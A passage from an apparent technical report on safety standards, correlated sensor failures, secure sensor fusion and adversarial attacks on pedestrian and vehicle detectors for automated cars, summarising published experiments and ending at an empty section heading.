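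Only ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity, starts from an attacker. Engineers identify what is worth attacking, trace the paths an attacker could take, and rate the harm and feasibility of each attack. The feasibility rating can take account of the attacker's time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the vehicle and window of opportunity, so it helps set limits on an attack set. Engineers may assign the resulting requirements to any component, and the standard has no special rule for placing measures inside or outside a neural network. The standard is awkward to apply to a coat patterned to mislead the network, because the camera records the coat accurately and nobody has tampered with the vehicle's data.

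None of the four documents has a rule for one attacker who defeats several measures at once. ISO 26262 treats common causes as sources of malfunction, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. No heading in the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 mentions attackers. Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts who think of a joint attack can record it as one attack path, but this does not return a requirement to its original grade the way ISO 26262 would. Because ISO 26262 obliges a maker to keep its safety and cybersecurity teams in contact, an assessor can still ask to see the same joint attack in both teams' analyses.

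By 10 February 2026, ISO had marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and on 3 March it closed comments on the second working draft of the new Part 9. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) lists AI among the topics for the new edition and gives 2027 as the expected date. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2028, with a formal draft for voting in late 2027. But ISO already lists a formal draft of Part 6, on software, so either Omnex's timetable is out of date or the parts are on different schedules. Until the new edition appears, makers have to work with the 2018 rules on splitting.

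### Redundancy and correlated errors

The standards leave it to judgement how much independence is "sufficient", but the effect of independence on the failure probability can be calculated. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) first estimated how much data it would take to show directly, without redundancy, that a system's perception is better than a human's. Using German road deaths in 2019 as the benchmark, they arrived at a minimum of 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year.

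Two independent detectors would reduce this to 52 million images, because each would need to meet only the square root of the target. The reduction is similar for the example car. Supporting the $10^{-6}$ budget directly would take three million encounters, but each of two independent detectors would need only about 3,700 without a miss to support a limit of one in a thousand. The 3,700 includes an allowance for making two claims at once.

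If the misses are correlated, the product no longer gives the right answer. For two detectors that each miss with probability $p$, and whose misses have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both miss is

$$p_{\text{both}} = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) \approx p^2 + \rho\,p$$

The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss the same pedestrians. For small $p$, it is also roughly the probability that the second detector misses a pedestrian whom the first has missed. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the results for the example fleet, which has 400,000 encounters a year, would be as follows.

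| Correlation of misses | Both miss, per million encounters | Pedestrians missed by both per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 251 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 240 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the two detectors together miss 6 pedestrians in 10,000, about 600 times as many as they would if their errors were independent. The second detector catches only 40% of the pedestrians the first one misses. Even a correlation of 0.01 produces eleven times as many misses as the budget allows.

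Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlations that occur in practice by training pairs of small networks on two sets of tiny images, one of handwritten letters and one of animals and machines. Pairs with the same training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights had error correlations of 0.71 on the letters and 0.73 on the animals and machines. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Separate training data reduced the correlation most, but even pairs that differed in all three respects had correlations of 0.58 and 0.65.

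They then tried to remove the correlation through training, by penalising networks for agreeing on a wrong answer. A strong penalty brought it below 0.3 on the letters, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. In a related experiment, all five networks in an ordinary group got roughly 4% of the letters wrong. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on two or three letters in a million.

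These were toy networks with high error rates, about 10% on the letters and 34% on the pictures, so the 0.6 figure could be too high or too low for detectors that miss one pedestrian in a thousand. The correlation was about 0.25 in the eighth of images where the networks were most uncertain, but close to 1 in the eighth where they were most confident. Good detectors are confident most of the time, so most of their few errors may be shared. But the figure close to 1 may be unreliable, because the most confident eighth probably contained few errors, and some of those may have been mislabelled images.

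A camera and a LiDAR also differ from each other more than two networks that look at the same picture do. To roughly imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues showed each network a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. They caution that the result does not transfer directly to physically different sensors. The result supports using different sensors, but not a claim of one in a million.

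Measuring the correlation doesn't reduce the amount of test data needed either. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. This is because finding out whether two detectors miss the same pedestrian more than once in a million encounters requires examining millions of encounters.

### The freight-train detector

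Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) are more optimistic. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, they designed an obstacle detector for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. Each module has two camera channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. Three such modules feed a final voter, which brakes the train unless all three agree.

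The designers' argument for independence follows the logic of a dependent failure analysis. The two channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and do not communicate with each other. Bad weather remains a common cause, but the designers expect at least one channel to detect that its images have turned to featureless fog or white noise, and the train then stops. The remaining concern is that both channels might interpret images in a similar way.

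With an illustrative miss rate of 4% per channel, a module whose two channels miss independently has a miss rate of 0.16%. If an obstacle or degraded images occur twice a day and all three modules are also independent, the hazard rate is $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, far below the tolerable $10^{-7}$. But every module relies on cameras, so their misses may be correlated. If the second module misses a quarter of the obstacles that the first has missed, and the third misses a quarter of those that both have missed, the hazard rate is $8.3 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, about 80 times the tolerable rate.

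Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that they have to verify that the channels are independent, and they propose a statistical test. For each image, an algorithm marks the pixels that led each channel to its answer, and a chi-square test checks whether the two sets of marks are related. If they are, the engineers retrain or restructure the network. Gleirscher and colleagues report no results from this test. It is hard to see how two good detectors could pass it, since the algorithm should mark pixels on the obstacle for both.

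A test on the misses would be more informative. Gottschalk and colleagues applied the chi-square test to their networks' errors and rejected independence for every pair with ordinary training. Passing such a test is weaker evidence of independence than failing it is of dependence. Suppose an engineer tests two detectors on 10,000 pedestrians, and each misses one in a thousand. The expected number of shared misses is 0.01 if the misses are independent and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.01, so the engineer will probably see none either way. At a correlation of 0.6, the expected number is six. The test can therefore rule out strong dependence in scenes like those in the test set, but not small correlations that are still enough to exceed the budget.

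A correlation measured on a test set gives no information about attacks, however large the set is. The correlation depends on the scenes as well as on the detectors, and an attacker chooses scenes that the test set doesn't contain. Gleirscher and colleagues advise checking the network for adversarial examples before testing, but that check covers one network at a time and doesn't show whether the other channel would miss the same obstacle. If a coat defeats both the camera and the LiDAR every time, but nobody in the test set wears it, the measured correlation may be zero even though the car will miss everybody who wears the coat.

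## Independence when an attacker chooses the failures

The car in the example could brake whenever its camera, LiDAR or radar channel reports the pedestrian. It would then fail to brake only if all three channels missed the pedestrian in the same encounter. Suppose the maker's requirement allows this in at most one encounter in a thousand for every attack in the attack set, and its engineers have measured how often each channel fails under attack. Multiplying the three rates would give a reassuringly small number, but the multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently, and an attacker has good reason to make them fail together.

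### Two bounds on joint failure

Let $F_i$ be the event that safeguard $i$ misses the pedestrian throughout the detection window. Let $a$ stand for one attack from the attack set $\mathcal{A}$ together with the scene in which the attacker uses it, including the weather and the viewing angle. The probability that safeguard $i$ fails under $a$ is $p_i(a)$, and its *worst-case rate* $w_i$ is the largest value of $p_i(a)$ over the whole set. The maker has to bound the largest joint failure probability:

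$$J = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} P(F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \dots \cap F_n \mid a)$$

With no assumption about independence, $J$ is at most the worst-case rate of the strongest single safeguard:

$$J \le \min_i w_i$$

All the safeguards can fail together only if safeguard $i$ fails, so under any attack $a$ the probability that they all fail is at most $p_i(a)$, which is at most $w_i$. This is true for every safeguard and every attack, so even under the worst attack the joint probability is at most the smallest $w_i$.

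The second bound requires *conditional independence given the attack*: once the attack and scene are fixed, one safeguard's failure makes another's no more likely. For two safeguards,

$$P(F_1 \cap F_2 \mid a) = P(F_1 \mid a)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1, a) \le p_1(a)\,p_2(a) \le w_1 w_2$$

The first inequality is the condition, and the second follows from the definition of a worst-case rate. Each further safeguard multiplies the bound by its own worst-case rate, provided it is no more likely to fail when all the earlier ones have failed. Under this condition, $J$ is at most the product of the worst-case rates.

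The following example uses invented miss rates for only the camera and the LiDAR under three attacks to show how far apart the bounds are.

| Attack | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Smaller of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned coat | 50% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Shaped object | 2% | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Object both patterned and shaped | 40% | 20% | 20% | 8% |

The LiDAR is the stronger safeguard, with a worst-case miss rate of 30%, so without any assumption both channels miss the pedestrian at most 30% of the time. Bounding each attack separately lowers this limit to 20%, because under the combined object the two channels can't fail together more often than the LiDAR fails alone. If the channels' misses are conditionally independent given the attack, the product of the worst-case rates is 15%, and the largest product for any single attack is 8%. If the engineers average each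 channel's rate over the three attacks and then multiply, they get about 5%, which isn't a bound because the combined object produces a higher joint miss rate.

If nobody had built the combined object, the engineers would test the other two attacks one by one and conclude that both channels fail together at most 2% of the time. The cruder bounds of 30% and 15% would probably still hold, because an object that has to fool two sensors will seldom fool either of them more often than an object designed for that sensor alone. Worst-case rates are the safer basis for a claim because an attack set almost always permits joint attacks that nobody has tried yet.

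Three safeguards with worst-case failure rates of 10% each are enough to meet the limit of one in a thousand if their failures are conditionally independent. Without that assumption, the maker can claim only one in ten for the three together, and would need one safeguard that meets the limit by itself.

Checking the condition takes fewer encounters under attack than in ordinary driving, where misses are rare. If the coat fools the camera half the time, 2,000 simulated encounters will produce about 1,000 camera misses, and engineers can count how many of those pedestrians the LiDAR also missed, though the result applies only to the coat they tested.

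### What makes failures dependent

If engineers fix every detail of the attack and scene, conditional independence holds almost automatically, but the result is useless. A network gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same input, so each safeguard either fails or doesn't. Every failure probability is then 0 or 1, and multiplying them gives the correct joint probability. But any safeguard that some attack in the set can beat has a worst-case failure rate of 1. Engineers get rates between 0 and 1 only by leaving some details open, such as the pedestrian's posture or exact distance. If two safeguards are sensitive to the same open detail, their failures become dependent again.

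Suppose a pedestrian carries a board, visible to all the sensors, with a pattern that fools the camera and a shape that fools the LiDAR. The board faces the car in half of all encounters, and both channels miss the pedestrian in exactly those encounters. Each channel then has a miss rate of 50%, and multiplying the two rates as if the failures were independent gives a joint rate of 25%. The true joint rate is 50%, and it rises to 100% if the attacker always keeps the board facing the car.

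Weather does the same on a larger scale. Suppose that under some attack the camera and the LiDAR each miss the pedestrian in 1% of encounters in clear air and 40% in fog, and that 5% of encounters take place in fog. Suppose also that the misses are independent within each kind of weather. Each channel's average miss rate is about 3%, and the product of the averages is just under one in a thousand, so the allocation seems to pass. In fact both channels miss in about eight encounters in a thousand. The difference is the covariance of the two rates across scenes:

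$$\overline{p_1 p_2} = \bar{p}_1\,\bar{p}_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(p_1, p_2)$$

An attacker who waits for fog succeeds even more often, in 16% of encounters. Attackers can exploit viewing angle in the same way. If a parked van leaves both sensors with a partial view of the pedestrian from one lane but not from the other, an attacker can determine which lane matters by choosing where to stand.

The covariance argument comes from research on software reliability, where programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), Littlewood and Strigini applied this kind of reasoning to computer security, where many people doubted that redundancy was worth much against a systematic attack. They argued that probability is a legitimate tool in security too, and that the benefit of a second layer depends on how differently the two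 layers respond to the same attacks.

Shared training data can give even very different networks common blind spots, and an attacker can look for them. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an earlier finding that adversarial examples transferred between fundamentally different kinds of model trained to read handwritten digits. This matters most for a car if its maker counts two camera networks as separate safeguards. A printed pattern can't transfer to the LiDAR network in the same way, but camera and LiDAR networks trained on the same drives may both be weak on an unusual body shape missing from those drives.

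If the camera and LiDAR channels share a clock, training cannot remove the dependence this creates. Suppose an attacker shifts the clock so that every measurement appears half a second more recent than it is. At 50 km/h the car travels 7 m in that time, so it places a pedestrian ahead 7 m farther away than they are. Both channels make the same error, so a check that compares them does not detect it. Shared calibration data, which records each sensor's position and orientation, has the same weakness if one wrong value shifts both channels' detections by the same amount.

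### Repeated attempts

An attack with a low success rate can still be almost certain to succeed somewhere. Suppose a roadside poster makes one passing car in a hundred brake falsely, and 1,000 cars pass it. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one car brakes is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

and on average ten cars do.

The calculation also assumes that the cars respond independently of one another. If they don't, the attacker is less likely to get at least one success. Suppose all 1,000 cars had the same network and passed the poster at the same angle in the same light. Either all of them would brake or none would, and the chance of all braking would be 1%. The average would still be ten. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) describes the same pattern in computer intrusions, where a worm that repeats one technique against a target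 usually fails every time or succeeds every time. Real traffic falls between full independence and identical responses, because the cars differ in speed, lane and model.

Attacks that hide pedestrians repeat more slowly, since each attempt also needs a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. But at a crossing where an attacker has left an object that hides people, a failure rate of one in 1,000 per encounter gives a 63% chance of at least one missed pedestrian over 1,000 independent encounters. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate has to be about one in 100,000. The failure rate a maker allows per encounter should therefore depend on how many encounters one attack can affect before somebody removes the object.

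Attackers can also test patterns before they reach the road. If 1% of new patterns reliably fool a given network, an attacker who tries 300 of them at home has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and will bring only a pattern that worked. The bounds should therefore use the success rate of the best pattern found in such a search.

### Limiting how many channels the attacker controls

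Control engineers have an alternative to multiplying failure rates. They assume that the attacker controls at most a certain number of sensors and can make them report anything, then check whether the remaining sensors still determine the right answer.

Marzullo (1990) set out an early method of this kind in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*. Each sensor reports a range, which contains the true value if the sensor is working properly. If at most $f$ of $n$ sensors are faulty, the fused interval runs from the smallest value that lies in at least $n - f$ of the ranges to the largest such value. This interval always contains the true value, because at least $n - f$ sensors are working and the true value lies in all of their ranges.

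Suppose the pedestrian is 22 m away. The camera reports 19 to 25 m, the radar 21.5 to 22.5 m and the LiDAR 21.9 to 22.1 m. If the fusion allows for one faulty sensor, the fused interval is 21.5 to 22.5 m. If an attacker makes the LiDAR report 35 m, no other range overlaps with it and the fused interval doesn't change.

A subtler attacker makes the LiDAR report 24.0 to 24.2 m, which overlaps the camera's range. The fused interval widens to 21.5–24.2 m, but it still contains the true distance, and a planner that uses the near end will brake in time. If the attacker also controls the camera and makes both sensors report about 35 m, the fused interval moves there too and the guarantee no longer applies.

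Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, checked the guarantee with theorem-proving software. He generally prefers a later fusion rule by Schmid and Schossmaier because, unlike Marzullo's, it ensures that small changes in the readings produce only small changes in the output. In the example, if the false LiDAR range starts at 25.0 m, it just touches the camera's range and the fused interval extends to 25.0 m, but if it starts at 25.1 m, the fused interval extends only to 22.5 m. An attacker could make the fused distance jump by 2.5 m from one frame to the next, which could confuse a tracker that estimates the pedestrian's speed.

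A pedestrian's position changes over time, and an attacker may tamper with a whole series of readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, analyse this case with a linear model:

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,x_t + e_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, such as the pedestrian's position and velocity, and the matrix $A$ advances it by one time step. The vector $y_t$ holds the readings of $p$ sensors, and $C$ maps the state to what they would measure without an attack. The attacker adds $e_t$, which may take any value for up to $q$ sensors and is zero for the rest.

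An algorithm can recover the state despite $q$ attacked sensors if and only if any two different states would produce different readings in more than $2q$ sensors. Suppose only two sensors can tell a pedestrian at 20 m from one at 30 m, and the attacker may control one of them. If one reports 20 m and the other 30 m, no algorithm can determine which is false. A third sensor that can tell the two distances apart would provide a majority for the correct one. The number of attacked sensors that a system can tolerate is therefore always less than half, and for almost all linear systems with $p$ sensors it reaches the maximum of $\lceil p/2 - 1 \rceil$. This maximum is one attacked sensor out of three or four, and two out of five.

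*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to apply to a car. A system tolerates $s$ attacked sensors only if any $2s$ sensors can be removed and the rest still determine the state. With three sensors and one attacked, removing any two leaves one, so each sensor must be able to determine the state by itself.

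The example car doesn't clearly satisfy this. The camera can only estimate distance, and the radar may not be able to tell a pedestrian from a signpost. For deciding whether something is a person, the car may in effect have only two sensors. That isn't enough to tolerate an attack on either one, because a disagreement between them shows that one is wrong but not which.

The car can decide the simpler question of whether an object is present by a vote among its channels. If it brakes when at least $k$ of $n$ channels report an object, an attacker must suppress $n - k + 1$ channels to hide a real object and deceive $k$ channels to create a false one. For three channels, the rules compare as follows.

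| Braking rule | Suppressed channels tolerated | Deceived channels tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Any one channel reports an object | 2 | 0 |
| At least two channels report it | 1 | 1 |
| All three channels report it | 0 | 2 |

The two tolerances always add up to $n - 1$. To withstand $q$ attacked channels in both directions, the car needs at least $2q + 1$ channels, the same limit Fawzi and colleagues found.

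Later work relaxed several of their assumptions. One was that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, because taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) reaches the same maximum when the set of attacked sensors changes from one moment to the next. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the condition on removing sensors to nonlinear systems, and *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) deals with noisy measurements, which make exact recovery impossible.

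*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) applies this idea to vehicles. For $N$ sensors, of which at most $q$ are under attack, its algorithm compares how closely the readings in each possible group of $N - q$ sensors agree with that group's average. With three sensors, one of them under attack, it compares three pairs. As long as $N - 2q$ is at least 1, every group contains at least one sensor that isn't under attack, so an attacker can't make a group agree closely on a value that is far from the truth.

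These guarantees are attractive because they hold whatever the attacker does within the channels it controls. But they hold only up to a fixed number of compromised channels, and a single object can compromise several at once. Marzullo's method and its successors protect the car from the patterned coat, which affects only the camera, but not from an object that fools the camera and the LiDAR together. A maker that claims the car tolerates one compromised channel therefore has to show that no attack in the attack set affects more than one. This is again a claim about independence, but an assessor can now challenge it with a single counterexample.

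Natural failures also count towards the limit. If low sun has blinded the camera, the car has already lost one of its three channels, and an attacker needs to control only one more. The fusion component must not be compromised either. *CRSF* (2026), which presents a protocol for combining sensor readings while keeping each one private, points out that an earlier protocol's guarantees fail once a corrupted sensor and the fusion server collude.

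### Stacks of weak defences

Image-recognition researchers have repeatedly tried to combine several weak defences into one strong one. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations against an attacker who knew the defence in full, and broke all three. They used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and measured an attack's *distortion*, the overall size of its changes to the pixels.

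The first combination, feature squeezing, simplifies the image in two ways. One reduces the number of colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other smooths the image, which removes large changes to a few. The system raises an alarm if the network's answers for the original and simplified images differ too much. Against attackers unaware of the defence, its designers had reported more than 99% detection accuracy on a test set of digits, half of them adversarial. Warren He and colleagues fooled the complete system on every digit they tried. Their attacks distorted the images by 4.76 on average, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone and 1.38 for a network with no defence.

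On the colour photographs, the attack on the complete system needed less distortion (0.60) than the attack on colour reduction alone (0.95). Adding a check shouldn't make a system easier to fool, so the search against colour reduction probably did not find the smallest change that would work. The measured distortions are upper limits on how much distortion an attacker needs.

The second combination had one general classifier and a set of specialists, each trained to separate particular groups of digits. It was meant to prevent an attacker from fooling them all at once. An attack by He and colleagues made the general classifier and all the relevant specialists agree on the same wrong digit every time, with 81% more distortion than was needed to fool a single classifier.

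The third combination is closest to an engineer's idea of layers, because its three detectors came from separate research groups. The system rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The attack evaded all three with an average distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for an undefended network. He and colleagues also built examples against each detector separately and recorded how often these evaded the other two.

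| Attack designed against | Fools Gong's detector | Fools Metzen's detector | Fools Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector added almost nothing against attacks designed for either of the others. Multiplying the 21% and 18% in the last row would suggest that an attack designed for Feinman's detector gets past the other two about 4% of the time. That estimate doesn't cover an attacker who designs for all three detectors at once, as He et al. did by including all three in the calculation that shaped the image.

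In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen published defences they attacked, although most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. Three of the thirteen were ensembles, groups of networks that decide jointly. In one, each network learned a different yes-or-no task so that the answers together formed an error-correcting code. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57%, which the new attack reduced to below 5%. Another combined networks of different numerical precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

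The remaining ensemble's networks were trained to disagree about the less likely answers, and its reported accuracy under attack was 48%. Most of that apparent robustness came from a test that stopped too early. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the size of the steps in the standard attack, accuracy fell to 26%. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times on each image lowered it to 7%. A different type of attack, also repeated a few times, reduced it to zero.

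The two bounds help explain why these combinations failed. Feature squeezing would have failed even with conditional independence, because each simplification, attacked alone at the recommended settings, failed on every digit and photograph in the test. The worst-case failure rates were therefore all 100%, and multiplying them still gives 100%. The designers' measured rates were far too low because they had tested their layers against attackers who didn't know about them.

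All the layers also examined the same image, so an attacker who knows them can combine their outputs into one score and adjust the pixels until every layer gives the wrong answer. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) adds that the usual measures of diversity assume ordinary inputs drawn at random, which is no longer true under attack. Two networks may make different mistakes on ordinary photographs and still be misled by the same small change to an image.

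The three detectors together still raised the required distortion by about 60%. If a physical limit had kept the attacker's distortion between the original value and the raised one, the stack would have stopped many of the attacks. For a car, a limit on the size of a printed patch might have this effect, but only if the carmaker can justify the limit.

This is strong evidence against a maker's claim that several software checks on one camera image are separate safeguards. It is weaker evidence against treating a camera and a LiDAR as separate safeguards. In the experiments, the attacker set every pixel directly, and every layer of defense received the same pixels. To fool both a camera and a LiDAR on the road, an attacker has to find one physical object that misleads two different kinds of measurement. That is harder, but experiments with real sensors are needed to show how much harder.

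### The case for many layers

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) agree in *ATHENA* that attackers easily get around small sets of weak defences, and propose using many more. Each weak defence transforms the image, for example by rotating, shifting or compressing it, and passes the result to a network trained on images transformed in the same way. An attacker's changes depend on fine detail, so a transformation that disturbs this detail may make them ineffective. No single transformation works against every attack, but with enough different ones, most of the networks may still get the right answer.

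They built ensembles of 72 such networks for digits and 22 for photographs in 100 categories. Against attackers who knew nothing of the defence, the ensembles usually made fewer errors than two leading single defences. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence fooled the majority vote in 7.4% of attacks when limited to small changes to a photograph, and in 71.8% with the largest changes allowed. With those largest changes, an average attack fooled 18 of the 22 networks. Each of these strong attacks took 34 seconds to compute, about 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended network.

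ATHENA's argument therefore assumes that the attacker can make only small changes, and either lacks time or has to compute a new attack for every image. These assumptions suit an online service that checks uploaded pictures but not a car, because an attacker can spend weeks designing one pattern, print it on a coat and wear it for months. The attack with full knowledge was also fairly weak. It built up each image from a one-step method, and the experience of Tramèr and colleagues suggests that a longer search would have done better.

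Meng and colleagues also report that a separate detector recognised 89.8% of the full-knowledge attacks on digits. Those attacks targeted the vote and didn't account for the detector, so the figure applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Meng and colleagues adapted it from Feinman's published code, and Feinman's detector missed more than 90% of the attacks that He and colleagues had designed against the other two detectors.

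Lohn makes the mathematical case for layers, though for computer networks rather than perception. If each of $n$ layers fails with probability $p$ and attackers make $N$ attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets through everything is

$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N$$

If each layer independently fails 43% of the time, ten layers keep the chance of a breach over five attempts at about 0.1%. If the number of attempts rises a thousandfold, to 5,000, about eight more layers bring the chance back to roughly the same level. A linear increase in layers can thus offset an exponential increase in attempts.

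The factor $p^n$ is the product of the layers' failure rates, so the formula requires the layers to fail independently under each attempt. It also requires the attempts to be independent of one another. A car with three sensor channels can't easily add eight more, and extra software checks on the camera image would probably share the camera's weaknesses. The model applies to a maker who can add protections that fail for different reasons.

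Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a layer they have defeated once stays defeated. They need only about $n(1-p)/p$ attempts. For three channels that each fail 10% of the time, an attacker who starts afresh each time needs 1,000 attempts on average, but one who learns needs about 27. The assumption that defeated layers stay defeated somewhat overstates the threat from a single physical object, because changing the object to fool the LiDAR may spoil the pattern that fooled the camera.

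Against attackers who learn, the layers protect mainly by giving the defender time to notice. In Lohn's example, a system has 15 layers that each fail on one attempt in 20, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. The probability of any breach then stays below 5% even with 100,000 separate attackers. But an attacker who owns an identical car can make those attempts in a private yard, where the maker has no chance of detecting them. The same formula then gives the attacker a success probability of 1, however many layers the car has.

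## Setting the network's own share

How much the camera network must withstand depends on which attacks the car's other safeguards would stop without it. Let $r(a)$ be the probability that all the other safeguards fail under attack $a$, and $n(a)$ the probability that the network fails too in those encounters. The whole car then fails with probability $r(a)\,n(a)$, so a limit $L$ on the car gives a limit for the network:

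$$n(a) \le \frac{L}{r(a)}$$

This doesn't assume independence, as long as engineers measure $n(a)$ only in encounters where everything else has failed. If $r(a)$ is already at or below $L$, the network needs no share for that attack.

Suppose $L$ is one in a thousand and the car brakes whenever any channel reports a pedestrian. With invented rates for the other safeguards, the limits might look like this:

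| Attack | All other safeguards fail | Network may fail at most |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned coat | 1 in 1,000 | Always |
| Patterned coat, LiDAR window dirty | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 |
| Patterned coat and a laser that masks the LiDAR's points | 1 in 2 | 1 in 500 |
| Life-sized poster of a pedestrian | Always | 1 in 1,000 |

The poster is the hardest case because of the braking rule. Under that rule, the network doesn't have to withstand most hiding attacks on its own, but nothing can overrule a false report from the camera.

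For the hiding attacks, "fail" means that the network misses the pedestrian throughout the 1.4-second detection window.

### Surviving the attacks tried

A maker can offer two kinds of evidence that a network meets such a limit. *Empirical robustness* means the network withstood the attacks somebody tried on it. *Certified robustness* means there is a proof that no attack within stated bounds can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of.

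Most published defences have only empirical support. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 of them on pedestrian detection, using 13 patch attacks and 11 detectors. It scored detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the people and makes few false detections. Patches designed to hide people cut the average AP to 0.31. With the best defence, NutNet, AP was 0.77 on average and 0.56 in the worst case. PAD did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, during which the example car would travel 400 m.

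Those patches targeted only the detectors, not the defences. Zheng and colleagues' adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the defences. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, also from 2025, reports a similar result for clothing in the physical world.

*Adversarial training* changes the network itself by adding attacked images with the correct labels to its training data, so the network learns to find the pedestrian despite the pattern. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeats this in rounds with a popular detector, YOLOv10, computing new patches against the hardened network, then training on them. Each round produced a better detector but also stronger patches, and new patches still kept the hardened networks below their normal performance.

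Part of the difficulty is the number of cases to train on. A patch can appear anywhere on an object, and the object can be anywhere in the image. *IPG* (2025) notes that this makes it impractical to compute a new patch at every training step. A network trained on a fixed set of patches may learn to recognise those patches.

### Whole-vehicle camouflage

Many newer systems use a *bird's-eye-view* (BEV) detector, which merges images from several cameras into one overhead grid and places objects on it in three dimensions. This might help against attacks, since a sticker that works from one angle may not work from another. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, found some support for this in simulation. An older patch, which they did not adapt to their test, lowered the average precision (AP) of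 a BEV detector called BEVFormer only from 0.618 to 0.601.

Their own attack covers the whole target vehicle with a pattern and lowered the AP to 0.191, so cameras with different views can't be assumed to catch each other's misses. The attack also transferred to networks it was not designed for, including a smaller BEVFormer whose AP fell from 0.721 to 0.285. A second BEV network is therefore a poor candidate for a separate safeguard.

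Lyu and colleagues also printed the pattern and stuck it on a full-size Audi. Each of four detectors detected the car 42% to 64% less often than the same car in normal paint. In the simulator, the attack still worked at 25 m and 40 m, roughly the distances that matter to the example car. These tests used a car, though, so they don't measure how often the attack would hide a pedestrian in a fully patterned coat.

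An assessor also has to consider other recent attacks. *SABER* (2025) presents an object that disrupts a BEV detector's perception of nearby vehicles without touching them. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) makes vehicle camouflage that people are less likely to notice, but it edits single images and doesn't model how the pattern would look from other angles, so it is weaker evidence of how the attack would work on the road.

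Blurring or compressing the images did little against the camouflage on the Audi. The strongest blur raised AP from 0.191 to 0.283, and heavy compression lowered it to 0.113. Adversarial training did much better. Lyu and colleagues retrained each detector on 500 simulated scenes containing the camouflaged car.

| BEVFormer version | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
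|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 | 99% |
| Small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 | 44% |
| Tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 26% |
| Base, also trained to map the road | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 | 84% |
| Small, also trained to map the road | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 | 88% |

The problem is probably still unsolved despite the 99%. The retrained networks had seen this camouflage in training, and Lyu and colleagues report no new camouflage designed against them. The experience with YOLOv10 suggests that a new camouflage would be more effective.

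Some of the recovery probably also came from the extra training on simulated images rather than from robustness to attacks, because the researchers had adapted the original networks to the simulator only briefly. A related network, which marks the areas of the grid that vehicles occupy, scored 0.509 on the car in normal paint before retraining and 0.614 on the camouflaged car afterwards. Robustness alone can't lift a score above its unattacked level.

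### A certified patch defence

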